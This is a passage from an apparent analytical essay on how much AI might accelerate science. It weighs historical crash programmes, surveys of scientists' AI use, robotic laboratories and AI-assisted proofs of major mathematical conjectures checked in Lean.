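Amodei expects his compressed century to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argues that this is on trend, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that gain came, as he acknowledges, from preventing childhood deaths, and it can't be repeated. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. At that pace, a century of progress would add 18 of the 75 years needed to reach 150. The default path therefore shows no sign of doubling the lifespan within a century.

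Ageing is also where his answer on trials works least well, because even a very strong drug would take years to show its effect on survival. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug halved the speed of ageing from the day a patient started it, after one year the patient would be biologically only six months younger than someone on a placebo, and their risk of dying would be 4% lower. The gap would grow to 19% after five years and 35% after ten. Even a drug that stopped ageing completely would lower the risk by only 8% after the first year. A drug that reversed ageing would be easier to test, since making a 70-year-old biologically 62 would halve the risk at once.

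Researchers can partly make up for small differences between trial groups by enrolling more people, or by counting illnesses as well as deaths. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record when they first develop a major disease of old age. Six years is a long time for one test of a cheap drug that doctors already know well, and the trial's organisers have struggled for years to raise the money.

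Amodei's solution is a biomarker, something measurable in blood or tissue that shows within months how fast a person is ageing. He says it must stay reliable even when researchers design drugs to improve patients' readings. That condition is hard to meet. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a later large trial, patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who did not.

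AI could search decades of stored blood samples for markers that predicted who would live longest, and researchers could quickly test in short-lived animals whether drugs that change a marker also lengthen life. Neither would prove that changing the marker lengthens human life. The first proof would require a trial that followed people for years, though later drugs of the same kind might then be judged by their effect on the marker alone. Doctors could start using the first drug before its trial finished, and people of 70 might reasonably choose to take it, but they would be relying on a prediction that it lengthens life.

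## Crash programmes: what happened when research effort rose suddenly

The COVID-19 vaccines that Amodei cites as evidence of fast testing came from a crash programme. AI would also raise research effort abruptly, so crash programmes are the closest historical evidence of what AI might do and of how large the duplication penalty (λ) is when effort jumps. The best-known American cases are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo moon landings and the vaccines. All three succeeded, so it is just as important to examine large efforts that disappointed.

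### The Manhattan Project

The physics behind the atomic bomb took more than forty years. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, begins with the discoveries of radioactivity and the electron in the 1890s. As late as 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Two chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and in February 1940 the US government made its first payment for research on the subject, $6,000.

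Official forecasts of when a bomb would be ready then changed surprisingly little. In May 1941 an American review committee said a bomb was possible, but not before 1945. That July a British committee estimated that it would take about two years. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that a bomb might be ready in 1944 if work was sped up, and by December he expected one in the first half of 1945. The first test was in July 1945. All these forecasts assumed a serious effort, so nobody can calculate how many years the crash programme saved.

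The cost forecasts were much worse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the original estimate at $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and the eventual cost at $2.2 billion. Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people took part before the war ended.

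Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers were researchers. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most. According to figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, Los Alamos and the separate research and development budget together cost $144 million through 1945. The sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, cost $1.58 billion.

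Those plants were expensive partly because the managers did not know which would work. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering three ways of separating uranium and one of making plutonium. They could not choose between them, so they recommended pursuing all four. The army general Leslie Groves took over in September, and the project dropped one method, the centrifuge, in November. It then skipped the usual small pilot plants and fixed the designs of full-size ones before the research was finished. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, a day before anyone achieved a nuclear chain reaction.

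Haste caused breakdowns that a pilot plant would probably have revealed. In the first electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium with giant magnets, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Its first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Builders started putting up the gaseous diffusion plant, which pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, before anyone could make a good enough barrier. By 1945 Groves was using the rival methods, which had looked like duplication in 1942, as successive steps in one process, with one plant partly enriching the uranium and another finishing it. He also added a fourth method, thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had rejected.

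### Apollo

The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) gives an independent forecast of how a slower moon programme would have gone. It put a landing at about 1975, after a further $26 billion to $38 billion of spending. Apollo landed astronauts in July 1969, roughly six years sooner, and cost $19.4 billion in total. About 400,000 people worked on it at its height.

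The Moon landing came earlier and cost less than the panel expected, so more money cannot explain it. The panel had assumed that NASA, the American space agency, would develop its Saturn rocket first and then, seven years later, a rocket called Nova that was about six times as heavy. NASA never built Nova, because in 1962 it chose to send a small lander down from a ship in orbit around the Moon and have it rejoin the ship afterwards. This reduced the launch weight so much that a larger Saturn could carry it. The panel had considered assembling a ship in orbit around the Earth, but did not expect any alternative to change the cost substantially. This is good evidence for people who expect a great deal from AI researchers, because a better plan made an entire rocket unnecessary.

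NASA also saved time on testing. The panel expected 16 flights of an improved Saturn before one carried a crew. NASA instead tested every stage of the Saturn V together from its first launch, and put astronauts on its third, in December 1968. The programme still fell behind schedule. *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a NASA study begun in May 1961, set out a plan for landing in 1967. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Investigators found many faults in design and workmanship, and NASA flew no crew for twenty months after the fire.

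Apollo also had a head start. Saturn and the engine that later powered the first stage of Saturn V were already in development in 1960, and their designers drew on rockets that Germany had built during the Second World War. The estimate of six years saved is only as reliable as the panel's date. President Eisenhower, who received the report, did not want to pay for a landing, and in 1959 the US Army had proposed one for 1965.

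### The COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised two vaccines that December. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Early in the pandemic Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, had predicted that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, which many specialists thought optimistic.

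Moderna and government scientists settled on the design of their vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared. The first volunteer received it in March. Making and testing the vaccine took nearly all of the eleven months, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

The US government's crash programme began in May. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, reports that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. The programme backed six vaccines based on three technologies, two of which had never been used in a licensed vaccine. Companies combined or overlapped the phases of their trials, ran some animal studies alongside tests in people, and started large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, from the federal health department, describes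 this as adding financial risk without making the product riskier. Every company still checked safety in a small group before starting its large trial.

The vaccine trials still involved some waiting. Moderna's two doses were 28 days apart, and regulators wanted about two months of monitoring afterwards, so following each volunteer took roughly three months however many others enrolled. The trials also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, which happened quickly only because the virus was spreading fast.

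Production fell behind as well. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, because manufacturers around the world wanted the same materials.

The eleven-month figure also excludes decades of preparation. Both authorised vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the separate inventions behind them. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made mRNA that did not provoke severe inflammation. The fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells grew out of research from the 1960s. The choice of viral protein came from studying why a vaccine for another respiratory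 virus had failed in 1966. In 2013, researchers found that the protein this virus uses to enter cells is a better vaccine target in the shape it has before entry. By 2016 they had worked out the pre-entry shape of the equivalent protein in a coronavirus related to the one that causes covid-19.

Lalani and colleagues identified $337 million of American public money behind this work from 1985 to 2019, or less than $10 million a year. Private investors paid for much of the rest. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Moderna and its German rival BioNTech each spent about ten years on research without a product on the market.

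So the preparation was slow partly because few people were doing it. Karikó struggled for years to win grants. More researchers could plausibly have finished it sooner, and AI might shorten such preparation by more than it shortens the crash programme itself. But more effort is not always enough. HIV vaccine research had received about $15 billion by the time the pandemic began, yet no vaccine had been licensed, because HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system.

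### Cancer and energy

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for a campaign against cancer like the efforts that "split the atom and took man to the moon". Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977, a little more than doubling after inflation. But the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

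In 1971 nobody knew what made a cell cancerous. One large programme looked for cancer-causing viruses, but most human cancers turned out to have other causes. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had originated in normal cells, which suggested that damage to a cell's own genes could cause cancer. In 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug that blocks the protein made by one such damaged gene. The extra funding helped to build the missing science, but this took decades, and developing drugs from it took longer still.

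This was a weaker test of a sudden rise in research effort than the Manhattan Project, because funding rose much less. Cancer is also many diseases, so no single breakthrough could have cured them all.

Energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had a budget nearer to Apollo's. The Congressional Research Service compares the programmes:

| Programme | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
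|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its height, 1975–80 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.1% |

Most observers consider the energy programme less successful than the other two. It had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its products had to compete with oil, whereas the government was the only customer for atomic bombs and moon rockets and hardly cared what they cost. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the case for expensive substitutes collapsed, and the corporation that Congress had created to support synthetic fuels closed in 1986. AI systems doing the research might have made those fuels work sooner, but the fuels would still have had to compete with cheap oil.

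### Which problems get a crash programme

Governments usually start crash programmes when the science looks ready. Bush was unconvinced by two American reviews in 1941 and pressed ahead only after the British report gave him specific plans for a bomb. Operation Warp Speed looked for vaccines that already had strong early data and could enter their final trials by November 2020. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues more generally that research in a crisis has to use the basic knowledge that already exists. The famous cases therefore show what sudden effort can do for a technology that is a few years away, but they are much weaker evidence about one that is thirty years away because nobody yet knows how to make it.

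People also remember the crash programmes that succeeded more than those that failed. The Soviet Union's programme to land on the Moon drew on much the same science as the American one, but its giant rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

AI would raise effort in many fields at once, whether or not they were ready. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran during the war, may therefore be a closer comparison. It supported dozens of projects, including radar, mass-produced penicillin and malaria drugs. Gross and Sampat found that regions with heavy wartime research produced more inventions, new companies and jobs for decades afterward. Medical research took less than 5% of OSRD's budget, but it helped make possible a surge in new drugs after the war.

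These effects are large, but they are not a measure of the return on sudden effort. A region can gain by attracting inventors from elsewhere, and the comparison does not show how much less OSRD would have achieved by spending the same money over twenty years. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's spending during the space race raised manufacturing output, but by about as much as other government spending does. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat themselves warn against generalising too far from the war.

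Crash programmes also take researchers away from other work. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists this kind of disruption among the main trade-offs that governments face. AI would have an advantage here because it would add researchers instead of moving them.

### What sudden effort implies for λ and serial time

None of these programmes gives a usable estimate of λ. The Manhattan Project has no forecast of a slower timeline to compare it with, and Apollo was both faster and cheaper than the panel's plan, so extra spending cannot explain its speed. Pandemic research as a whole did involve duplication. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* cites a database of 10,608 projects from 201 funders by July 2021 and reports widespread concern about waste, but nobody has estimated λ from this evidence.

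The programmes do show how rival designs save time, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose each vaccine candidate has a one-in-three chance of working and takes a year to test. Testing one at a time takes three years on average. Testing six at a time takes 1.1 years, so sixfold effort makes the search 2.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.56. Testing sixty at a time takes one year, and λ drops to 0.27. Within a single project, then, λ falls as effort rises, because the search always takes at least as long as one test. The value of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use may suit a whole economy, where extra researchers can move to other problems, but it is too high for a hundredfold rise in effort on one invention.

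Serial time was more flexible than ordinary practice suggests. Vaccine companies told GAO that they normally finish one phase before starting the next, partly to limit their losses if a product fails. When the government took on that risk, the companies avoided years of waiting. Estimates of serial time based on past projects are therefore probably too high for any project with a sponsor willing to pay for failures.

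AI researchers would not supply that money. Lalani and colleagues traced $31.9 billion of American public spending to the mRNA vaccines. Of that, $29.2 billion bought doses, many of them ordered before anyone knew the vaccines worked. Better predictions from AI could make such early orders less risky and so easier to justify. But to save time on fusion in the same way, a government would have to order the demonstration plant before the experimental reactor had run, much as Groves ordered the plutonium plant before the first chain reaction.

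## Working laboratories: hours saved and hypotheses waiting to be tested

Most researchers work in laboratories with ordinary budgets, outside any crash programme, and they have adopted AI quickly. In one global survey, 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier (cited in Aiken et al., 2026). In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study of how scientists use AI. Scientists report saving a good deal of time, but many also have more ideas than they can test.

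### What scientists use AI for

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on three kinds of evidence. The researchers used automatic classifiers to pick out the scientific work from about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model. They also compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

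Scientists used Gemini mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for making predictions and generating data. The survey respondents used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so a study of chatbots alone would miss much of how scientists use AI. But we can't tell from a record of requests whether the answers were useful, or from citations of a specialised model what anyone discovered with it.

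Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

Checking uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall (2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven can do 52 hours' worth of work, 16% more than before. If they spend a quarter of the saved time checking, the gain is about 12%.

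A growing backlog could be good news, because it lets a laboratory choose the best ideas to test. But Codreanu told Gamble in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses. The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of, say, a budget cut. And because the team recruited scientists through online panels, frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

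*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, covers a more enthusiastic group, academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. It analyses about 580,000 messages that 1,819 of them sent over five weeks. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by task and nobody read them. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Only 0.4% were requests for a piece of research from start to finish. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for an explanation, a check or a revision.

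Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the programme's members, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026) gives a range from 2.83 times for coding to 1.35 times for managing research. These much larger estimates are compatible with a 16% gain if scientists use AI for only part of the week. At a ratio of 1.9, eight hours of work with AI would take about fifteen hours without it, a saving of about seven hours.

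Both companies' figures for time saved are the scientists' own guesses. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who points out that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. OpenAI's respondents may be such enthusiasts, since they had applied for the free access and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

Even so, few of them expected close to a century of progress in a decade. Liao and colleagues asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 98% expected AI to bring it sooner. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 72% expected to gain at least three years, but only 22% expected to gain seven or more. Saving seven of the ten years would be a 3.3-fold speedup, so nearly four in five expected their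 field to speed up by less than that.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. Data analysis was the largest use, at 34% of sessions in the ordinary version and 48% in the coding version. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4% and 2% respectively, although the 528 scientists Anthropic consulted considered it the most important task for new discoveries. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that scientists use AI most where it already works well, not where they say the hardest problems are. OpenAI found that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop ideas, but it counted any scientist who sent at least three messages on the subject, so its finding doesn't contradict this pattern.

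None of these studies measured discoveries or compared scientists who had AI with similar scientists who did not. A widely quoted 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, seemed to do both. It reported that a large company had given AI to more than a thousand materials scientists, team by team in random order, and that those who had it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Articles about AI and science still cite the 44% figure, but it should not count as evidence.

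### If half the work is at the bench

Suppose a project takes 20 months, with ten spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and ten on work in the laboratory. If AI does the desk work instantly, the project takes ten months. That doubles the pace, but better AI can't increase it further unless the laboratory work also takes less time.

More generally, if bench work takes a share b of a project's time, and AI makes bench work r times as fast and desk work k times as fast, the project runs 1 / (b/r + (1 − b)/k) times as fast. The table uses b = 1/2.

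| Desk work | Bench work unchanged | Bench work twice as fast | Bench work 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Instant | 2 | 4 | 24 |

If the bench work is unchanged, making desk work instant rather than ten times as fast raises the overall pace only from 1.8 to 2 times the original. Economists apply the same logic to whole economies in weak-link models.

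Some fields need more physical lab work than others. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test their ideas on a computer, though they may still run short of computing power or good data. In biology, chemistry and materials science, physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), which describes a study by Anthropic. If AI did everything else, scientific output in these fields would be three to four times as high in Anthropic's model, compared with 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics. In the same model, wide adoption of today's AI multiplies output by 1.4 in chemistry and by about 2 in computing.

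By the formula above, if bench work makes up 40% of the total, the gain is limited to 2.5-fold. Anthropic's model instead holds the research budget constant, so money that used to pay for thinking can presumably pay for more bench workers, perhaps at lower wages. The gain then comes from running more projects, not from finishing each one sooner. The model leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials, which would rise with the number of experiments. In OpenAI's survey, 44% of the scientists named limited funding among their main constraints.

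The example also assumes that AI leaves the number of experiments unchanged. If better planning makes half of them unnecessary, the bench work falls to five months and the limit on the speedup rises to fourfold. The limit therefore depends on how many experiments a laboratory can skip and how quickly machines can do the rest.

### Robots at the bench

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with a program that chooses their experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program uses a model of what is already known to select the next experiment, then translates it into instructions for the equipment. The robots carry it out, and the program updates its model with the result before choosing again. Simpler robotic laboratories automate a fixed procedure and leave the choice of experiment to people.

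One of the best recent results comes from a search for a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that robots made powders of metal alloys, equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a machine-learning model used the results to predict which compositions would work. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60.

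A twelvefold speedup in lab work would greatly change the results, as the last column of the table shows, but this search suited robots unusually well because the samples were alike and quick to make and test. The 60 weeks is also an estimate, because nobody ran the slow version. Finding a catalyst is an early step, and an industrial catalyst has to keep working for thousands of hours. A robot does little to shorten that test.

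Most bench work suits robots less well. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that anything with animals is much harder. He also said automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Sharing them would help, as at Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry, where researchers can use more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space without buying their own robots.

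Robots also make mistakes that someone has to catch. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made just over forty new inorganic materials in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed the identification of many of them, and the journal later corrected the paper. The robots had produced samples faster than anyone could reliably identify them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that A-Lab did make target compounds, but that nobody should describe the result as a settled discovery of that many new materials.

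Faster analysis may relieve that bottleneck. Chemists identify a powder from the pattern it makes when X-rays scatter off it, and *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites models that analyze these patterns about a hundred times as fast as the standard method. The paper proposes a system that would accept a model's quick prediction only when its estimated uncertainty is low, and would otherwise make a real measurement. This rule is sensible, but unfamiliar materials are the most likely to need the slow measurement. The paper also argues that when a valuable experiment can process only a few samples at a time, running it now takes up most of the schedule and the AI's planning takes very little.

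### Simulating before testing

Simulation saves bench time by ruling out bad candidates before anyone makes them. Protein design is the most advanced case. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, for instance to block it, and designing one used to take a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that two versions of Claude, using existing prediction software, designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, so a laboratory would need to make only three to five designs per working binder.

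The computing cost up to $10,000 per target. A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described how Claude had rewritten more than 30 of these prediction programs in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. Improving the tools it uses is one way AI could offset the rising difficulty of research.

Someone still has to make and test the proteins, and the design competition that Anthropic announced along with the faster software includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. A binder also needs much more work, including trials in people, before it can become a drug. Protein simulation works as well as it does because biologists spent decades measuring protein structures and put the results in a public database. Hall reports that the data to train such models are hard to get for larger and more complex experiments.

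By late 2026, robots and simulation together could plausibly cut bench work tenfold in searches through many similar molecules or materials. I expect them to help much less with mouse studies, crop field trials and wear tests on parts. Many distant technologies need both kinds of work, and the slower kind would then take up most of the time.

### More papers and the same amount of progress

If AI makes scientists more productive, they should publish more papers. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao and three co-authors published a study in *Nature* of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI, from early machine learning to recent chatbots. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers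 as those who did not, but their work covered a range of topics about 5% smaller.

The threefold difference is not the effect of AI alone, because ambitious and well-funded scientists probably took up AI earlier, and they would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate AI that can carry out long tasks by itself. The study measured papers and citations, which are weak evidence of whether a field is closer to a working technology.

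In *Could AI slow science*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more papers could mean less progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the explanation that the easy discoveries are gone, pointing out that new fields keep opening.

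They put more of the blame on the number of papers. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and when there are too many, they focus on work that is already famous. Unfamiliar ideas are then likely to go unnoticed, so researchers whose careers depend on publishing have good reason to avoid them. AI that makes papers easier to produce would strengthen both effects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

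They also worry about problems that don't depend on the number of papers. Mistakes in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots arrived. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding an extra circle to an orbit whenever the observations didn't fit.

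About half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it broadened research agendas. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. If AI both writes and reviews papers, fewer people may notice errors.

But a flood of papers can't be the main reason that research productivity has fallen. It also fell in chip engineering and corn breeding, where researchers work mostly for companies that reward them for better chips and seed, so some of the difficulty must lie in the problems themselves.

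AI could also ease the shortage of attention. A model can read every paper in a field, including those that nobody cites, and rerun the calculations behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors if journals and funders reward the work. I think this ability to search and check the literature is the best answer to them, particularly for a project with a physical goal. A team trying to build a better battery can ignore a thousand bad papers if a model finds the one useful result among them, and the team will learn whether that result was right when it builds the battery.

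That answer assumes models will look beyond the popular topics. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity whom 许 quotes, fears that researchers who take their ideas from AI will crowd into the same topics. If she is right, the duplication penalty for AI research would be larger than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume with their λ of 0.75.

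## Mathematics: old problems solved once thinking was the only limit

Bench work limits how much AI can speed up a laboratory project. A mathematical proof needs no animals, reactors or factories, and a computer can now check a long one within hours or days. The bench share is therefore zero, and a project speeds up as much as the thinking does. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, some of which experts had expected to stay open for decades.

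### Mathematics was getting harder too

Mathematicians' careers show some of the same signs of rising difficulty as inventors' careers. Jerrold Grossman reported in 2002 that more than 90% of mathematics papers in the 1940s had a single author, but barely more than half did by the 1990s. In 2019 Jan Brendel and Sascha Schweitzer found that mathematicians were getting older when they first published alone in a leading journal. These signs are indirect, since email and cheap flights would also have encouraged collaboration.

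Matrix multiplication gives a more direct measure. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians have tried to lower the exponent ever since. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the record. The exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, a yearly pace about 120 times slower than between 1969 and 1990.

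### What a proof checker does

Checking used to be slow as well. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. The referees gave up after several years, saying they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to turn the argument into a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic.

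Lean is the language mathematicians most often use to write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI found the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous,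 because Lean would accept the proof.

Buzzard sets out four checks: whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the kernel can be trusted. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, so the most careful checks also use independently written kernels. These precautions matter especially for AI-written proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI also withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean proofs, because of a sign error.

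### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer at a predictable average rate as numbers get larger. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies the tightest possible limit on how far the actual count of primes can stray from the count that rate predicts. Formally, the hypothesis is that the important zeros of a function called zeta all lie on a single line. Thousands of published results assume it is true.

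Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, 167 years after Riemann's paper. Earlier that year, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician had asked the company's model, Claude, to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it produced a new related result. Alpöge dates the work on his proof from 6 October to 16 November. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the argument adapts a method mathematicians had used for a simpler version of the problem, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. He also writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

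The proof ran past 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Dozens of people compiled it within a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the right statement and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports checks of both versions, and six kernels took five hours to check the shorter one.

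AI may not have brought this result forward by much. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. Nearly all previous human attempts were wrong, but if this one is right, people would have settled the hypothesis at about the same time without AI.

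### Focusing waves and turning needles

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says that waves can stay extremely focused for only a very short time, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its peak. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and that an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, using an auxiliary equation that nobody had tried before. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

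Mathematicians already knew that a proof of local smoothing would settle two other central conjectures, so the AI result proves both of those in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a question from 1917 about how little room a needle needs to turn around. A set that contains a needle pointing in every direction can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Wang and Joshua Zahl did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. Stein's restriction conjecture limits how concentrated a wave can become when its frequencies all lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere.

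People therefore supplied the problem, the partial results and the links between the conjectures, and the model found the missing proof. People still have to understand that proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them.

### Matrix multiplication

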